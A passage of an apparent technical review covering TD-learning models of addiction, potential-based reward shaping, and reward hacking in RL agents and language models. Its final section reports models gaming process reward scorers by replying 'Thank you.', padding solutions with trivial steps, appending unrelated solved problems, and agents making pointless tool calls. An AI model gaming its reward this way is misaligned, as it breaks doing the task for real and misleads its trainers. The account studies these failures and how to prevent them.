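Jaffe and colleagues therefore looked at the seven nicotine rats that had worked hardest for the first cue after it had predicted the drug. These rats made 74% of their presses on the working lever for the second cue, compared with 91% for the first. The eight corresponding food rats dropped from 92% to 66%. The drop in the nicotine rats was not statistically significant, and Jaffe and colleagues take this as a sign that blocking was absent. But with only seven rats, a 17-point drop could easily be real and still not reach significance. The study also didn't compare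 these rats with equally responsive rats whose first cue had not predicted nicotine, so the evidence that nicotine cues escape blocking remains weak.

The model's central step has better support. Janak's group undid blocking with artificial dopamine bursts, and these bursts also interfered with extinction when the group timed them to a missing reward. A dopamine burst can evidently have the effect that Redish's model requires, but it is less certain that a drug produces the right kind of burst at every dose.

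The theory also predicts that cocaine and the signal for it should both continue to raise dopamine in an experienced animal, whereas with food the dopamine burst moves from the reward to the signal. Redish cites measurements in rats that found this. However, any theory in which cocaine releases dopamine directly makes the same prediction, including theories in which the brain learns to expect the release.

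### What happens during abstinence

The model fits addiction less well once the drug stops. Each visit to the situation without the drug produces an ordinary negative error. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of 7.18 that took 500 doses to build would fall below 0.5 after four such visits. Because the value grows slowly and steadily but falls fastest when it is highest, such a learner should be easy to cure by exposing it to the cues without the drug.

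Redish acknowledges that TD learning describes extinction poorly, especially the return of an extinguished response. He also notes that dopamine neurons can reduce their firing much less than they can increase it, which might make unlearning slower than learning. To fix the model, he proposes that the learner treats the time without the drug as a new situation. The old value would then survive and could return when the learner goes back to the old surroundings.

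When a person avoids both a drug and its cues, a TD model leaves their values unchanged. Yet animals often seek a drug more after a longer period of abstinence, an effect called incubation of craving. *Discriminative stimuli are sufficient for incubation of cocaine craving* reports an experiment in which rats learned over ten days to press a lever after one light, which signaled that cocaine was available, and not to press it after another. No other cue accompanied the injections, but drug-seeking in response to the first light still grew during abstinence. Redish's equation cannot produce this growth, because it raises a value only when the drug arrives.

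The link between relapse and responses to cues is less direct in people than in laboratory animals, and it may depend on how well a person can inhibit a habit.

### Raising the standard

Dezfouli, Lucas, Mokri and colleagues (2009) revised Redish's model to include how long drug use reduces sensitivity to reward. Their learner compares each reward with a baseline that depends on the average reward it receives, and long exposure to the drug raises that baseline.

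In the example above, a rise of 0.025 in the standard would cancel the surge, and the drug's value would stop growing. Other rewards, such as food, would then fall short of the standard and lose some of their appeal. This fits the experience of long-term users better than endless growth does. However, a model with an extra adjustable quantity can also fit more results by chance.

### Habit, wanting and competing systems

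Other researchers think that compulsive drug seeking comes from habit rather than from the value of the drug. Barry Everitt's review *Neural and psychological mechanisms underlying compulsive drug seeking habits and drug memories* describes how this habit develops over weeks of training. At first a rat seeks the drug because it expects to get it. Later the surroundings and cues prompt the response directly, and control shifts to different parts of the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps to select actions.

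On this account, an addicted person may reach for a cigarette without valuing it highly at that moment. Experimenters usually test this with devaluation, making the outcome unattractive and checking whether the animal still works for it. Everitt's group made such questions easier to study with drugs by having rats make one response to seek the drug and another to take it. Experimenters can then change the taking response alone and see whether seeking changes too.

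Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge propose instead that drugs make the brain's "wanting" system more sensitive. A cue can then set off a strong desire for a drug that the person no longer much enjoys. Redish regards the values in his model as closer to wanting than to liking, so the two theories overlap. But in his model only situations that lead to the drug gain extra value, while a more sensitive wanting system should also strengthen cues for other rewards.

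Two studies favour the wider effect. In *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation*, rats learned that a cue predicted an ordinary reward, then received cocaine, and then went without the drug. The cue later made these rats press a lever more, but had no clear effect on rats that had received no cocaine. Each group had only about a dozen rats. *Nicotine enhances the ability of cues to control behavior* found that nicotine strengthened the effect of cues for sucrose in mice. The cues had never predicted either drug, so Redish's surge could not have raised their value. The cocaine experiments also found more habitual control, so drug exposure can produce effects that support both rival accounts.

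Redish later moved towards a broader view. In *A unified framework for addiction*, Redish, Jensen and Johnson (2008) treat addiction as the result of several weaknesses in how brains make decisions. A person's planning system might favour quitting while their habit system still drives them to seek the drug, and a runaway learned value would be only one possible fault. This view fits the mixed evidence, since different drugs and different people need not share a fault. But it is harder to refute, unless researchers can identify which fault a person has before seeing how that person responds to treatment.

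*Rethinking computational models of addiction* (2025) objects to TD models more generally, because they fit a view of addiction as a brain disease and may misrepresent what addicted people experience. It calls for models that take more account of a person's psychology and circumstances. Redish's model accounts for circumstances to some extent, since a simulated user chooses the drug less often when the alternative is better. It explains much less about why someone started using the drug, or what the drug does for them.

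### A drug in the game of Snake

Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to apply Redish's idea to a Q-learning program that played Snake. In this game, the player steers a snake that grows by one cell when it eats a seed and dies when it hits a wall or itself. The researchers added a "drug" that gave k times the reward of a seed but made the snake grow by u cells. A large k made the drug tempting, and a large u made the rest of the game harder.

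They counted the agent as addicted if it preferred the drug even though the position afterwards was worth less. Writing r for the reward from a seed, and assuming that the other move eats a seed, the agent prefers the drug when

k × r + γV(after drug) > r + γV(after seed)

The most that seeds could still bring is r for every free cell on the board. If the drug's immediate reward outweighs even that, the agent will always prefer it. On a board of n by n cells, with a snake that starts at length L, this gives the condition

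(k − 1)/γ > n² − L

They also required k to be less than u, so that the drug would give less reward than seeds for each cell of growth.

Their board was 8 by 8, the snake started at length 4, and γ was 0.9, so the first condition requires k to be above 55. The second requires u to be even higher, so a single drug would fill almost the whole board. Their strongest version used a k of 6 and a u of 8. They say it meets both conditions, but (6 − 1)/0.9 is about 5.6, far below the required 60. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for the agent to prefer the drug, so the agent could still have become addicted. However, the experiment did not test the formula.

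Behzadan and colleagues trained each version 20 times. Agents in the comparison version, where the drug gave no reward or growth, scored higher than agents in either version with a rewarding drug. The agents with a rewarding drug could have avoided it and played almost the same game as the comparison agents, so they probably missed reward they could have had. But they ate only slightly more drugs than seeds, and the difference was not significant. The researchers suggest that these agents had settled on a mediocre strategy that more exploration could correct, which would be an ordinary failure to learn the game well.

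The Snake program also lacks the central feature of Redish's model, the surge D that keeps the error above zero. Its drug is only a larger reward, which the agent can learn to predict. With a top reward of 120 and a γ of 0.9, no correct value can exceed 1,200. A faithful test would add a fixed amount to the update each time the snake ate the drug, whatever the agent expected, and measure whether the agent's preference for the drug kept growing with use.

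Behzadan and colleagues present the work as a step towards understanding wireheading, in which an AI system pursues its reward signal in ways that defeat its designers' long-term aims. Their agent stored its values in a table and could not alter its own reward. Its poor play on a small board is not evidence that more advanced systems would become addicted or tamper with their rewards.

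## How can a machine be rewarded for progress without losing the goal?

A program rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may wander for a very long time before it gets any reward. Designers therefore often add shaping rewards, which are extra rewards for apparent progress. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) traces the idea to animal training by Skinner, who taught rats to press a lever by first rewarding any movement towards it.

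A shaping reward does the same job as a conditioned reinforcer, but the designer writes it into the reward function instead of the program learning it. There it counts just as much as the reward for reaching the goal. Both can divert behaviour, but a conditioned reinforcer normally loses its power when nothing good follows it, whereas a shaping reward stays rewarding for as long as the code awards it. A program that collects shaping rewards for ever predicts them correctly, so it has no prediction error to learn from and its behaviour does not extinguish.

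### Going in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their explanation: "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

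*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a similar case. The designers of a soccer robot rewarded it for touching the ball, and the robot learned to stay beside the ball and touch it as often as possible.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, a program that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players score points by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the program scored 20% more on average than human players.

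A small bonus can outweigh a large goal because the agent can collect it without end. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while every step of a loop gives 0.1. With γ at 0.99, going round the loop for ever is worth

0.1 + 0.099 + 0.098 + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10

Even an agent one step from the goal would get more reward by turning back. The bonus would have to be below 0.01 per step for reaching the goal to give more reward, and lower still for an agent that starts far away.

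Harutyunyan and colleagues reproduced the bicycle's failure on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner. The agent received a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. An agent that alternates between right and left gets a bonus every other step, which is worth about 50 in the long run. Across 50 runs, the agents with this bonus took longer to reach the goal as training went on.

A bonus the agent can collect only once is safer. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that such a bonus cannot accumulate but can still change which route the agent prefers. For example, a single bonus of 0.1 would justify a detour of about ten steps on the way to a goal worth 1.

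### Charging for the way back

The bicycle program could profit from circling because it gained reward when it got closer to the goal and lost nothing when it moved away. Ng and colleagues proposed a rule that takes the reward back. The designer gives every state a potential, Φ, which is a number for how promising that state looks. The shaping reward for each step is then

F = γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

Klassen illustrates the rule with a row of states that leads to a goal worth 100 points, where every step loses 1 point and there is no discounting. If each step forward earns a bonus of 3 and steps back earn nothing, a step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, and the agent can repeat this forever. If the potential instead rises by 3 from each state to the next, a step back loses 3 points in addition to the usual 1. The round trip then loses 2 points, as it would without shaping.

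With discounting, the shaping rewards over three steps add up to

[γΦ₁ − Φ₀] + γ[γΦ₂ − Φ₁] + γ²[γΦ₃ − Φ₂] = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

The first bracket adds γΦ₁ and the second subtracts it, and γ²Φ₂ cancels in the same way. Only the potentials at the start and end of the path remain. If the path ends at a state with a potential of zero, or goes on forever, the total is −Φ₀.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent passes through states with potentials of 1, 2 and 3 before it reaches a goal with a potential of 0. Its shaping rewards are 0.8, 0.7 and −3, which sum to −1 after discounting. If it returns from the second state to the first and then continues to the goal, its rewards are 0.8, −1.1, 0.8, 0.7 and −3, and the discounted total is still −1.

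Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy by the same amount from a given starting state, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The best policy stays best, and a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. Single steps in a loop can still bring positive shaping rewards, as Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, but no policy can raise its total shaping reward by going round the loop.

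### What the theorem requires

Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential-based form is necessary, in the sense that for any other bonus based on the agent's steps, there is some task in which the bonus makes a worse policy look best. A designer who knows nothing about how the world works or where its rewards are can therefore rely only on potential-based bonuses and on multiplying all rewards by the same positive number. Other bonuses may be safe if the designer knows more.

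The other condition is that no potential can be left over when an episode ends, because the agent keeps it as extra reward. Suppose a maze has a goal worth 1 and a dead end that ends the episode with no reward. If the dead end has a potential of 5 and γ is 0.99, an agent that gets there in ten steps keeps about 4.5, so it will prefer the dead end. The usual solution is to give every terminal state a potential of zero. Without discounting, the proof also requires that every policy eventually reaches a terminal state.

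Researchers disagree about episodes that a time limit cuts short. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, say that the last state before a cut-off also needs a potential of zero. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, leave that state's potential in place because, by their limit of 324 steps, discounting has reduced what it adds to the total reward to at most 4% of the largest potential.

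### Learned value as a potential

Adding the shaping reward to the ordinary reward gives r + γΦ(next) − Φ(now). If Φ is the learner's own value estimate, V, this is the TD error, which the actor in an actor-critic program learns from. In effect, the actor already receives rewards shaped by the critic's estimates. This is why learned signals in such a program do not normally create the endless loops that supplied bonuses do. The error is positive when the agent reaches a valuable signal and negative when it goes back.

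If Φ equaled the value of each state under the best policy, the best action in every state would bring a shaped reward of zero on average, and any worse action would bring less. The agent could then judge each action by its immediate shaped reward. However, a designer who knew those values would already have solved the task.

Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use the next best thing, which is the program's current estimate. Their potential is k × V, where k is a constant, and it changes whenever V does. The target for the current state becomes

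r + γV(next) + k[γV(next) − V(now)]

The subtraction helps prevent the feedback that worried Minsky. Suppose the light and the tone always lead to each other without any reward, both have a value of 1, γ is 0.9 and k is 0.5. The target for the light is 0.9 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 1) = 0.85, so its value falls. Without the subtracted term, the target would be 1.35, so its value would rise.

Adamczyk and colleagues proved that a table of values converges if k lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). Each state's value then settles at its ordinary value divided by 1 + k. Within a state, shaping lowers the value of every action by the same amount, so the program makes the same choices as it would without shaping.

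When γ is 0.99, the upper limit for k is only about 0.005. The limit exists because the values can overshoot. In the example above, let the light start at 1 and the tone at −1. The light's target is −0.9 + 0.5 × (−0.9 − 1) = −1.85, and the tone's is +1.85. If the program replaces both values with their targets, they change sign and grow in size at every update. With a learning rate of 0.5, however, the light moves only to about −0.43 and the tone to +0.43, and both soon approach zero. A program that learns in small steps may remain stable with k far above the proven limit.

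Adamczyk and colleagues got their best overall results on 40 Atari games with a k of about 2, some 400 times the limit. The median score rose from about 45% to 60% of the human level. With the best of six settings for each game, the program improved by more than 10% in 21 games and did worse in 6. These last two figures are too favorable because the researchers chose each game's setting after seeing the results, with only five runs of each setting.

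Faster updating may explain part of the gain. Adamczyk and colleagues show that, for a simple TD learner, their method is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1 + k and dividing the rewards by 1 + k. A k of 2 would triple the learning rate. The equivalence is less exact for a program like DQN, but comparing the method with an ordinary DQN at several higher learning rates would show how much the shaping itself contributes.

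### When the potential keeps changing

The added rewards can still cancel if the potential changes over time. Suppose an agent enters a state with a potential of 2, and the designer raises that potential to 3 before the agent leaves. The agent gained 2 on arrival, so it must lose 2 on departure. If it loses 3, the two terms no longer cancel. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2012 that the best policy stays the same as long as the program uses the same potential for a state when the agent arrives and when it leaves.

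*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result. Its potentials come from a model that interprets images and text, and the designers keep improving them throughout training.

Bahrpeyma is rightly more cautious about such methods. If a program like DQN updates the potential for one end of a stored step but not the other, the potential terms no longer cancel. If it updates both ends, each step has a valid shaping reward, but the problem the program is learning changes slightly whenever the potential does. Bahrpeyma concludes that the theorem does not guarantee that the original task's best policy stays the same when the potential depends on the learner's own value estimates, as in Bootstrapped Reward Shaping. Adamczyk and colleagues' own proof does guarantee this, but only when the values are stored in a table and k is small.

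Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to turn any bonus into a safe one. Their program learns a second value function from the negative of the bonus and uses it as the potential, which here depends on the action as well as the state. On the grid with a bonus for moving right or down, the program learned to reach the goal much faster than one without shaping.

But their proof shows that once the second value function has settled, the average shaping reward equals the original bonus. If that bonus would make circling the best policy, the converted version should too. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Behboudian and colleagues showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) that the method can change the best policy. Their alternative gradually reduces the shaping to nothing by the end of training.

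Another solution is to give the bonus at once and take it back later. Bahrpeyma describes a method of this kind by Forbes and colleagues for tasks that end. If γ is 0.99 and the program gives a bonus of 0.1, it must subtract about 0.111 ten steps later for the two to cancel after discounting. The best policy stays the same if the program takes back every bonus before the episode ends and if no shaping reward depends on what the agent does afterwards.

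### The same best policy, but different learning

A potential that doesn't change which policy is best can still make that policy easier or harder to find. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains why by comparing two Q-learning programs that store their values in tables. The first starts with every value at zero and receives potential-based shaping rewards. The second receives no shaping rewards, but starts with each action's value equal to the potential of its state.

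Suppose both programs step from a state with a potential of 1 to a state with a potential of 2, with γ at 0.9 and no ordinary reward. The first program's error is its shaping reward, 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. The second program's error is the discounted value of the next state minus the value of the current state, which is also 0.8. Wiewiora proved that the two programs make the same updates throughout learning if they have the same experiences.

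They also choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on the differences between action values, as in most common methods. For these programs, potential-based shaping has the same effect as a set of starting guesses for the action values. This equivalence does not generally hold for neural networks or for potentials that change during training.

Wiewiora warns that if a program's starting guesses are too low, the time it needs to find the goal even once may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. With optimistic guesses in a world without randomness, the time grows much more slowly.

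Müller and Kudenko show that even a perfect potential can fail. They used the true value of each state as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid. When all the action values started at 1 or −1, the program did not learn the task within 100,000 steps. When the action values started at zero, it learned quickly, although its performance took longer to settle.

The reason lies in the first update. Before the program has learned anything, trying an action raises its value only if

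r + F > (1 − γ) × starting value

If γ is 0.95 and the values start at 1, the right-hand side is 0.05. A good step with a shaping reward of 0.03 then lowers the action's value, and the program tries something else. If the values start at −1, the right-hand side is −0.05, so a bad step with a shaping reward of −0.03 raises the action's value, and the program repeats it.

The size of the potential matters too. If the state next to the goal has a potential of 5 and the goal is worth 1, the agent's first arrival at the goal gives it a reward of 1 − 5 = −4. The agent has already received the difference in earlier steps, but it needs time to learn this and may avoid the goal at first.

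Müller and Kudenko solve this by adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state, chosen to cancel the effect of the starting values and of any fixed reward per step. On a smaller version of the task with a reward only at the goal, the program learned the best route within 250,000 steps only when the constant was right.

But the correction can cause trouble at the end of an episode. In another version, the program lost 1 point at each step. With γ at 0.95 and starting values of zero, the correct constant was −20, so the program received a shaping reward of about 20 whenever an episode ended, even if it had only reached the time limit. Some programs learned quickly, while others kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had run out of time.

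Khabibullaev and Dandekar found similar problems in a more realistic setting. Their agent had to cross a small grid through the only gap in a line of lava, and could see only the 7-by-7 block of squares in front of it. They trained ten agents with each type of shaping, using PPO, a widely used actor-critic method.

| Shaping reward | Success at the end of training | Early episodes that ended in lava |
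|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 23% |
| Bonus for getting closer, with no loss for moving away | 0% | 8% |
| Potential based on straight-line distance | 61% | 53% |
| Potential based on the shortest safe path | 93% | 29% |

The simple bonus and the straight-line potential contained the same information about distance, so the difference between them comes from the form of the reward. With the simple bonus, an agent could earn about 2 in the long run by going back and forth between two squares, while the goal's own reward was less than 1. None of the ten agents learned the task, nor did another ten on a grid with a wall in place of the lava.

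Agents trained with the straight-line potential did not learn clearly better or worse than agents trained without shaping, probably because the potential often led them towards the lava rather than the gap. It also made early deaths more than twice as common. The potentials were negative and rose to zero at every ending, so stepping into lava halfway to the goal brought a shaping reward of about 0.5, compared with 0.12 for the best step forward. An agent that dies gets the same total shaping reward as one that reaches the goal, so dying is never the best policy. But a new agent learns about the immediate reward long before it learns about the total.

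Even the better potential sometimes prevented learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar reduced the agent's view to 5 by 5 squares on the grid with the wall. Three of the 10 agents trained with the shortest-path potential went in loops and never learned, while all 10 trained without shaping succeeded. Adding a constant to the potential did not solve this, and the cause is still unknown.

### When the main reward is wrong

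Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the original reward, even if that reward is a poor measure of what the designers want. OpenAI trained the racing-boat program on such a reward, the game's own score, which did not directly reward progress round the course. Hitting targets was therefore the program's primary reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) instead describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy, which would be true if the main reward had been for finishing the race.

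If OpenAI had kept the score as the reward and added a potential for progress round the course, circling in the lagoon would still have been the better policy. The designers would first have had to reward finishing the race, and could then have based the potential on the distance left to the finish.

Krakovna and colleagues give another example, in which a robot arm was supposed to put a red block on top of a blue one. The designers rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm turned the block over instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a better learning algorithm may find unintended solutions like this one where a weaker algorithm would not. Shaping that speeds up learning could have the same effect, because an agent that explores more efficiently may also find the unwanted solution sooner.

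## What happens when language models are rewarded for steps and style?

A language model working on a hard mathematics problem may write hundreds of words before it receives any reward, and that reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. Some designers therefore reward the steps too, as Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded their bicycle program for riding towards the goal. Like the bicycle program, the models have often collected the extra reward without getting any nearer to an answer.

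### Rewards for the final answer

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the terms of reinforcement learning to a language model. The model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The reward is usually zero until the answer ends. Designers commonly set the discount factor to 1 because answers have a limited length, but this also removes the limit that discounting places on rewards that accumulate along the way.

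The final reward may come from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. In mathematics and programming, a simple program can instead give a verifiable reward if the answer matches the known one or the code passes its tests.

Many current methods compare several answers to the same question. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), each answer gets an advantage:

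advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are right and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.46. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.62 and each wrong one −0.54. Training makes every token of the right answers more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely.

GRPO has no critic and does not bootstrap, so it does not pass value back from one line of the answer to the line before. A pointless line in a right answer gets as much credit as the decisive one. According to Yang and colleagues, nearly all current methods for language models also assign credit from complete outcomes.

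### Scoring each step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. One way to train it is to have people judge steps one by one, which is slow. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, note that the most widely used collection needed 800,000 human judgements to cover 12,000 problems. Another way is to have a model complete an unfinished solution many times and score the latest step by the fraction of completions that reach the right answer. If six of eight do, the step gets 0.75.

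*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes scores for whether a step is correct from scores for how likely it is to lead to success. A score for likely success estimates value, as a TD learner does. It rewards a step because similar steps have usually led to a right answer, just as a click rewards a dog because food has usually followed. Scores for correctness are less like the click, although correct steps also tend to accompany correct answers.

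A process reward model usually learns beforehand from other solutions and stays fixed while the language model trains. If the language model finds a type of step that scores well but doesn't help it reach a correct answer, the score does not fall. This means there is no extinction, as there would be in an animal. The same is true of a shaping reward. Some methods keep updating the scorer from final results, which brings them closer to the animal case.

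Step scores work well for choosing among finished answers. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions per problem. A process reward model, which scores each step, picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a model that scored only whole solutions. Training a language model to earn higher step scores is riskier, because it changes what the model writes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that if the scorer rewards steps that merely look plausible, the language model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

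### Adding up the scores

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame much of the trouble on the usual way of combining step scores. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with its own score plus all the later ones, discounted by γ. Cheng and colleagues use the lowest score instead, since a single wrong step can ruin a solution. If the worst step is number w, then

return at step t = lowest score from step t onwards, if t ≤ w

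return at step t = 0, if t > w

Suppose a model sets up a problem well, makes a mistake in the calculation and then rounds the wrong result correctly. With γ at 1, the two methods give these returns:

| Step | Score | Summed return | Minimum-based return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the problem | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.7 |
| Calculates wrongly | −0.7 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Rounds the result | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

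Before any comparison with other answers, summation makes the set-up more likely and the calculation less likely, even though the solution failed. Cheng and colleagues show the same pattern in a real training example with three planning steps and six solution steps. Summation strengthened the planning steps and weakened the incorrect solution steps. After enough such training, the model planned its solutions but never carried them out.

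Summation also lets returns grow with length. If every score lies between −1 and 1, a 30-step solution can have a summed return anywhere from −30 to 30. Thirty steps that each score 0.9 sum to 27, while three such steps sum to 2.7. The minimum-based return is 0.9 in both cases and always stays between −1 and 1, which keeps updates moderate and removes the reward for padding a solution with extra steps.

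The minimum is also biased, however, because an extra step can lower it or leave it unchanged but never raise it. A model that stops after one excellent remark keeps a high score that it would risk by making a full attempt.

To apply the method, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score by a weight and add up the results as usual. The weight is e^(−score/T), divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the steps. They set T to 0.1, which gives the wrong calculation in the table more than 99.99% of the weight.

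They trained three models from the Qwen2.5 family on about 8,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the average accuracy of each model's best saved version on five sets of test problems.

| Reward during training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| Verifiable rewards only | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| Minimum-based step rewards only | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
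| Step rewards, plus known answers for 10% of problems | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

Summation did far worse. Training collapsed at update 25, even when the model also received some verifiable rewards, and by update 80 average accuracy had dropped to around 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. Minimum-based returns reached a given accuracy in about 30% of the updates that verifiable rewards needed.

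The case for step rewards over verifiable ones is weaker than the table suggests. The five scores behind the 49.3% average have a mean of only 48.3%, so one of the published figures must be wrong. If the average is wrong, the two kinds of reward tied on that model. Most of that model's gain from adding known answers came from a single test, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. The gain on the other four tests together was less than one point. The other two models improved by two to three points, which is more convincing because it happened in both.

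### What the minimum did not fix

With step rewards alone, the minimum only delayed the failure. At about update 270, the share of right answers fell sharply while the step scores kept rising. The model had begun to reply "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The scorer reads from left to right and scores each step based on what comes before it, so it gave these replies high scores even though no solution followed. The same failure appeared in every experiment that relied on step rewards alone.

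Checking replies against known answers for about 800 of the 8,000 problems prevented this, because an empty reply never matches the answer. The step scores supplied most of the training signal, but the known answers made the reward also depend on solving problems.

Even this safeguard can fail. In one run with doubled step rewards, the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker marked as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues tried treating such solutions as wrong, but this helped little because the model produced forms of repetition that their detector missed.

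### From 19 steps to 39, or down to one

Rahman and colleagues trained their scorers without an answer key. A model checked each solution 16 times, and for their best scorers a majority vote decided whether each step was correct. They then used the scorers to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B under several reward rules. One rule combined the share of correct steps with the scorer's verdict on the whole solution, which was 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

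reward = 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

A failed solution with 19 steps, three of them marked wrong, gets a reward of 0.4 × 16/19, or about 0.34. Adding 20 trivial but correct steps raises the reward to 0.4 × 36/39, or about 0.37. The gain is small, but GRPO divides differences in reward by the standard deviation within the group. If all the solutions to a problem fail, their rewards differ only by small amounts like this, and the division makes those differences as influential as the difference between right and wrong on another problem.

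The number of steps rose steadily during training. In one example, the model correctly solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps after 80 rounds of training and in 39 steps after 270. The longer solution used separate steps to state that each of two expressions was a number in some base. If the scorer marked every step as correct, the extra steps didn't increase the reward, because the share of correct steps would have been 100% without them. The model may have carried over a habit that increased its reward on problems it got wrong.

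Another rule had the opposite effect. In a solution of K steps, each correct step earned 1/K and each wrong one −1/K. Training then subtracted the average reward per step, μ, from each step, divided by the standard deviation, σ, and credited each step with the total from there to the end. If all K steps are correct, the first step's credit is

(1 − K × μ) / σ

When μ is 0.05, the first of ten steps gets 0.5/σ and the last gets 0.05/σ. A solution written as a single step gets 0.95/σ throughout, so the model put its whole solution into one step. Cheng and colleagues had seen the same collapse when they subtracted a per-step average, and they avoided it by using a per-token average instead.

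Rahman and colleagues found a cruder exploit when the reward came only from the scorer. After failing a problem, the model added an unrelated one that it could solve, and the scorer gave the whole response full marks. Rewards reached the maximum while test accuracy fell almost to zero. Requiring exactly one answer, with nothing after it, stopped this.

With that requirement in place, the model trained on the verdict alone averaged 47.4% on six tests, compared with 43.9% for training on known answers. An answer key is therefore not always necessary, at least with a capable scorer and strict format rules. Rewarding agreement among the model's own answers worked at first, but after 150 rounds the model was giving the same wrong answer every time.

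### Step rewards for agents that use tools

Step rewards are more useful for an agent that edits files or runs commands, because it may take dozens of actions before anyone can judge the result. They also give the agent more ways to appear productive without making progress.

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a model to edit film trailers. The model used software tools to inspect footage, choose and order shots, cut them and add sound. A second model scored each turn, and the researchers added this score to the outcome signal with a weight of 0.5. The weight stayed fixed for all 50 updates in one version and fell to zero between updates 20 and 30 in another.

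| Reward | Overall score | Score on the longest tasks | Runs that hit a limit before finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.284 | 0.152 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.3% |
| Outcome and steps, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 44.1% |
| Outcome and steps, weight falling to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 | 6.2% |

The fixed step reward encouraged useful habits, such as looking at more frames, but the agent overdid them. It made 166 tool calls per task, compared with 52 under the outcome reward, and often ran out of turns while still gathering evidence. After update 30, its step rewards kept rising while its outcomes got worse.

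Fading out the step reward kept much of the early benefit. Nearly all the gain came from the longest tasks, where good and bad turns were most mixed and a single final score was least informative. On two of the three shorter kinds of task, the outcome reward alone did slightly better. Zhao and colleagues chose when to fade the reward after seeing training with a constant step reward go wrong, so a designer would not know the right moment for a new task in advance.

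Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, instead limit the step reward for agents that write software and operate a computer's command line. An attempt earns 1 for success and −1 for failure. Each stage of the work, such as finding the fault or testing a repair, adds or subtracts 0.5 in a successful attempt and 0.2 in a failed one. A step in a failed attempt can therefore earn at most −0.8, while a step in a successful one earns at least 0.5 unless it breaks a rule. Training uses the stage rewards only when none of a group's attempts succeed or at least three-quarters do, because comparing outcomes is less informative in those groups.

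A language model judges some of the stages, so an agent might still earn reward through pointless activity. Wang and colleagues therefore added simple programs that penalise repeated or pointless commands. These checks never give a positive reward, so the agent can't gain by exploiting them. In a test on real software faults, an agent trained with the checks solved 56.0%, compared with 49.4% for one trained without them. The agent trained without them also repeated commands 67% more often than the untrained model. The comparison covers only 30 rounds of training, but the checks are meant to prevent this kind of rise in repeated commands.

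*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) addresses the same problem in agents that operate phone screens. It replaces a judge's opinion of each step with milestones that a program can verify.

Liu and colleagues describe other ways to tie step rewards to results. One method for writing code counts the step reward only if the program works. Another uses step scores only to compare the reasoning behind correct answers. A third rewards the change in score from one step to the next, so most of the terms cancel when the rewards are added up, as they do in potential-based shaping.

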